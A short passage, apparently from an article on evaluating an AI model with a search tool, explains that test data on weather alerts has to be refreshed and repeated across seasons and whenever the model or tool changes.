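Stable facts also need to be checked before each round, since even a ranger station's telephone number sometimes changes. The season affects which alerts a test can cover. Fadurudeen collected alerts over four days in late October and recorded almost none for tornadoes, tropical storms, heat or fire weather. A developer whose users ask about wildfires has to repeat the test in the fire season, and again whenever the model or the search tool changes.
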